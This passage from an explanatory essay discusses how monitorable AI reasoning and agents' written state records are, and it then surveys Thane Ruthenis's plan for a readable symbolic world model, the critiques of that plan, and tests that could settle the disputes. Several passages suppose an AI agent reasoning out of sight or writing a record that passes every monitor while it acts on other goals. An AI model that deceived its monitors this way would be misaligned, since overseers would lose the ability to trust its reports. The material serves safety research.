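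In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the blogger draganover (2026) collected further evidence that better text prediction leads to better unwritten reasoning. The post also cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its activations through the same layers several times and so can compute more between written words. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sees a similar trend in its pre-release tests of models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

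Neither OpenAI nor the institute tested written states, so applying their results to them is an inference. An agent that reasons well without text has less need to consult its record, and one with good control over its text could write a record that passes every check while it acts on something else.

Written states have some protection that free-form reasoning lacks, because a program can check their entries and a developer can hide the history behind them. On a very long task, the agent may have no other way to remember what happened at the start. But hiding the history protects only the facts recorded in the state. The network's general knowledge of how things work is in its weights, and an agent that reads "door: locked" still uses that knowledge to decide what a locked door implies, whatever rule its notes contain. A code world model with a separate planner avoids this problem.

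Even when a model needs its written record to complete a task, the record may leave out information a monitor needs. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates several things a monitor might want to predict, including the steps a model took and the reasons for its answer. An agent might depend on its record to remember which files it has deleted but never write down why it deleted them.

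Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the model's output. The method needs no labelled examples, and because it uses no monitor, the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one. It improved monitoring in all three tested models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because training had compressed it. In models without this problem, monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses, and the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer.

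The reward is based on mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Mutual information stays the same under any reversible code, so adding ten to every number in a record would not change the reward. The reward also depends on what the record reveals about the model's output, not about the world. The entry "I will go left" fully reveals the corridor agent's next move but gives no information about the door. A developer would therefore need to combine a reward like this with a check on whether the entries are true.

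### The case for a standalone symbolic world model

These difficulties arise because the network can function without the readable account that accompanies it. The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis wants to extract or build a standalone world model.

Ruthenis made the first version of the argument in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, which argues that being able to read and edit everything an AI knows about the world would be enough to make it safe, even if people could not read or edit its plans or values. Developers could find the concept they want the AI to pursue and train the AI towards it. They could also discard everything except the world model and train a new decision-maker on it, or write a search procedure over it by hand. If the new decision-maker has no other source of knowledge, its choices have to depend on the model that people can read.

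The essay gives two reasons to expect such a model to be readable. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis, that useful concepts are mostly features of the world and not of the mind that forms them. If so, an AI should arrive at many of the concepts people use, or at ones people could learn. The other is that many parts of an AI would need to look things up in the same world model, which should force the model into a consistent format. Researchers who worked out the format could then read the whole model at once instead of one concept at a time.

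Ruthenis concedes that the evidence for a single shared world model is mixed. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower as being in Rome but did not mention it when asked about Rome. Ruthenis suspects that researchers have not yet seen the shared world model properly, and that it may form fully only in more capable systems.

The 2025 plan, *Research Agenda*, no longer depends on what existing networks contain. Ruthenis wants an automated process that turns data into a world model written in a symbolic language such as Python. Understanding that model should be like learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook together.

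The world has levels, and the parts of a thing are roughly independent once you know its high-level state. In symbols,

p(part 1, part 2, … | high-level state) ≈ p(part 1 | high-level state) · p(part 2 | high-level state) · …

In a photograph of the corridor's door, the left half helps you guess what is in the right half, mostly because both show whether the door is open. Once you know that it is open, the left half is of little further help. The high-level state (here, whether the door is open) is the information that the parts share.

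People exploit this structure by breaking complicated things into pieces small enough for working memory. To predict how a recession will affect one company, you can reason about the economy and then about that company, without modelling every other company. Ruthenis treats human understanding as evidence that a large world model can consist of steps that are each simple once you understand the earlier ones.

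Compression is supposed to find these steps automatically. The shortest description of a large body of data stores shared information only once, at the level where it applies, so a powerful enough compressor should discover the hierarchy. If Python turns out to be a poor language for describing the world, the compressor can define a better one, at a price:

total length = length of the new definitions + length of the world model written with them

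The shortest definitions should build up from Python in simple steps that a person could follow. Using a large neural network would make a definition much longer, because every weight counts toward its length.

Ruthenis also responds to the long record of failed symbolic AI. Those systems searched for knowledge by moving from one symbolic structure to the next, a very inefficient way to learn. The new process could learn by any method, as long as its output is symbolic.

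This plan has no experimental results yet. Ruthenis considers the theory of learning abstractions well developed, but the plan also needs a way to recognise the same object in different data and a way to sort raw data into comparable samples. Recognising objects requires abstractions, which can only be learned from sorted samples. Ruthenis had no firm approach to the sorting and gave an optimistic estimate of three to five years for the whole project.

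### Knowledge that people can't write down

One commenter on the plan rejected the premise about human understanding, arguing that experts in most fields can't spell out what they know. Fluent speakers follow grammar rules they can't state, and scientists have a sense of which projects are worth pursuing. Ruthenis replied that everything people consciously know, including all of science and technology, is already in a form they can retrieve and reason with. The commenter answered that science is a collective effort and can accumulate only what people can explain to each other, while the individual steps of discovery often stay opaque.

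Ruthenis and the commenter disagree partly about how good the readable model has to be. Both agree that it would contain a great deal of new knowledge, but the commenter doubted that it could compete with ordinary AI. As a wild guess, the commenter said that a readable model extracted from a hypothetical GPT-10 would be about as useful as GPT-6. Ruthenis expects translation into a readable form to add a roughly fixed amount of length, because a program in one general-purpose language can always run in another through an interpreter. That would keep the translation short, but it doesn't guarantee that a person could understand it.

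The performance losses measured so far are much smaller than four generations. Steerling-8B lost little accuracy to its layer of named concepts, and agents that had to maintain executable world models roughly kept up with those that wrote plain notes. But opaque networks still did most of the computation in both cases, so neither result measures how much performance would be lost without them.

Another commenter cited a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, which shows that powerful predictors must also be complex. Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is complex too, and people use it by reading only the articles they need. This is a fair answer, because the theorem limits how short a predictor can be, not how well it can be organised. But the comparison is less reassuring for a program that makes predictions, because the parts of a simulator act on each other, unlike Wikipedia's articles. With 100 modules,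 there are 4,950 pairs that might interact.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised a different problem. The world has endless details to learn, down to the wrinkles in shirts, and he thinks only an agent with goals can decide which are worth learning. Ruthenis replied that people could make these decisions by choosing the data. The experiments with code world models partly support Byrnes, because well-chosen actions revealed more about hidden rules than random ones did. A person could choose the actions in simulations that small, but it is much less clear that people could do so for a model of the whole world.

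A commenter who works on program induction, the automatic writing of programs that explain data, said the plan would need a revolution in that field. Researchers already use neural networks and hierarchical representations, and the commenter couldn't see what Ruthenis would add. Ruthenis answered that tools from another field can make a problem much easier, but preferred to explain the details in private. Publishing them could be risky, since a method for building a powerful world model would also help anyone trying to build a powerful agent.

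### What a name guarantees

Even if the process worked, its output might be less readable than it looked. John Wentworth, whose work on natural abstractions Ruthenis builds on, explained why in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a textbook diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, and either can make a sidewalk wet and slippery. The labels make the diagram look easy to understand, but the calculations don't use them. If you replace "sprinkler" and "rain" with random strings, the model works the same way, and the same mathematics could describe how exercise and room temperature affect sleep. Working out what each variable stands for is then as hard as finding what a neuron responds to.

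In the corridor program, a person can trust the names because they can read all the rules. Suppose instead that a system learns a variable from recorded runs and a language model names it `door_locked`. If the locked door was the only thing that stopped the agent from moving in those runs, the variable might really mean "the last move failed", and the name would still fit every run. The variable would then also become true when the agent bumps into the wall at the left end of the corridor, even if the door is open. A reviewer who trusted the name would look for a fault in the door.

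In a comment on Wentworth's post, one reader agreed with the point but found the title too strong. A model with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to understand than one with 5,000, but if the models have a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is easier. Today's symbolic models look readable partly because they are small, and a model of the whole world would be large.

Wentworth's argument needs qualifying for written states, because a language model uses names that a conventional planner would ignore, as QwQ-32B's trouble with the disguised stacking puzzles showed. A misleading name in a written state can therefore mislead the agent as well as the reviewer.

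### Disputes that an experiment could settle

Wentworth's point about names is the easiest to test. Testers could replace every name in a learned world model with a random string, let readers run the program and change its variables, and measure how many variables the readers identify correctly. They could also measure how often each variable behaves as its original name implies in situations designed to distinguish similar meanings, such as bumping into a wall while the door is open.

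Researchers could test whether unwritten accounts are displacing written ones by giving the same long tasks to a series of increasingly capable models. For each model, they would measure how much performance drops without the written record, and repeat the editing test with the original observation visible and hidden. If the drop disappears in more capable models and edits lose their effect, written states are following the same trend as chain of thought. If edits keep their effect when the observation is hidden, hiding it still makes models rely on the written record.

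The dispute about cost comes down to a ratio:

cost of readability = compute the readable system needs / compute an opaque system needs for the same performance

If each GPT generation takes about 100 times the compute of the one before, a lag of four generations means a compute ratio of about 100 million. Researchers could measure this ratio at several system sizes in one domain. A constant ratio would support Ruthenis, and a ratio that rises steeply with size would support the critics. The readable system would have to make its predictions without help from an opaque network, because otherwise the test would leave out most of the compute.

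Researchers can also test the premise about levels one domain at a time, by measuring how much information the parts still carry about each other once the high-level state is known. A low value would support the premise in that domain, but it wouldn't show that a practical process can find the right high-level state.

Researchers could test whether a piece of expertise has a compact symbolic form by training a network to predict experts' judgments. They would then measure how closely a readable program can match the network as they allow the program to grow longer. If a program of manageable length matches the network, the expertise has such a form. If every program falls short, the question stays open, because a compact form may exist that nobody has found yet.
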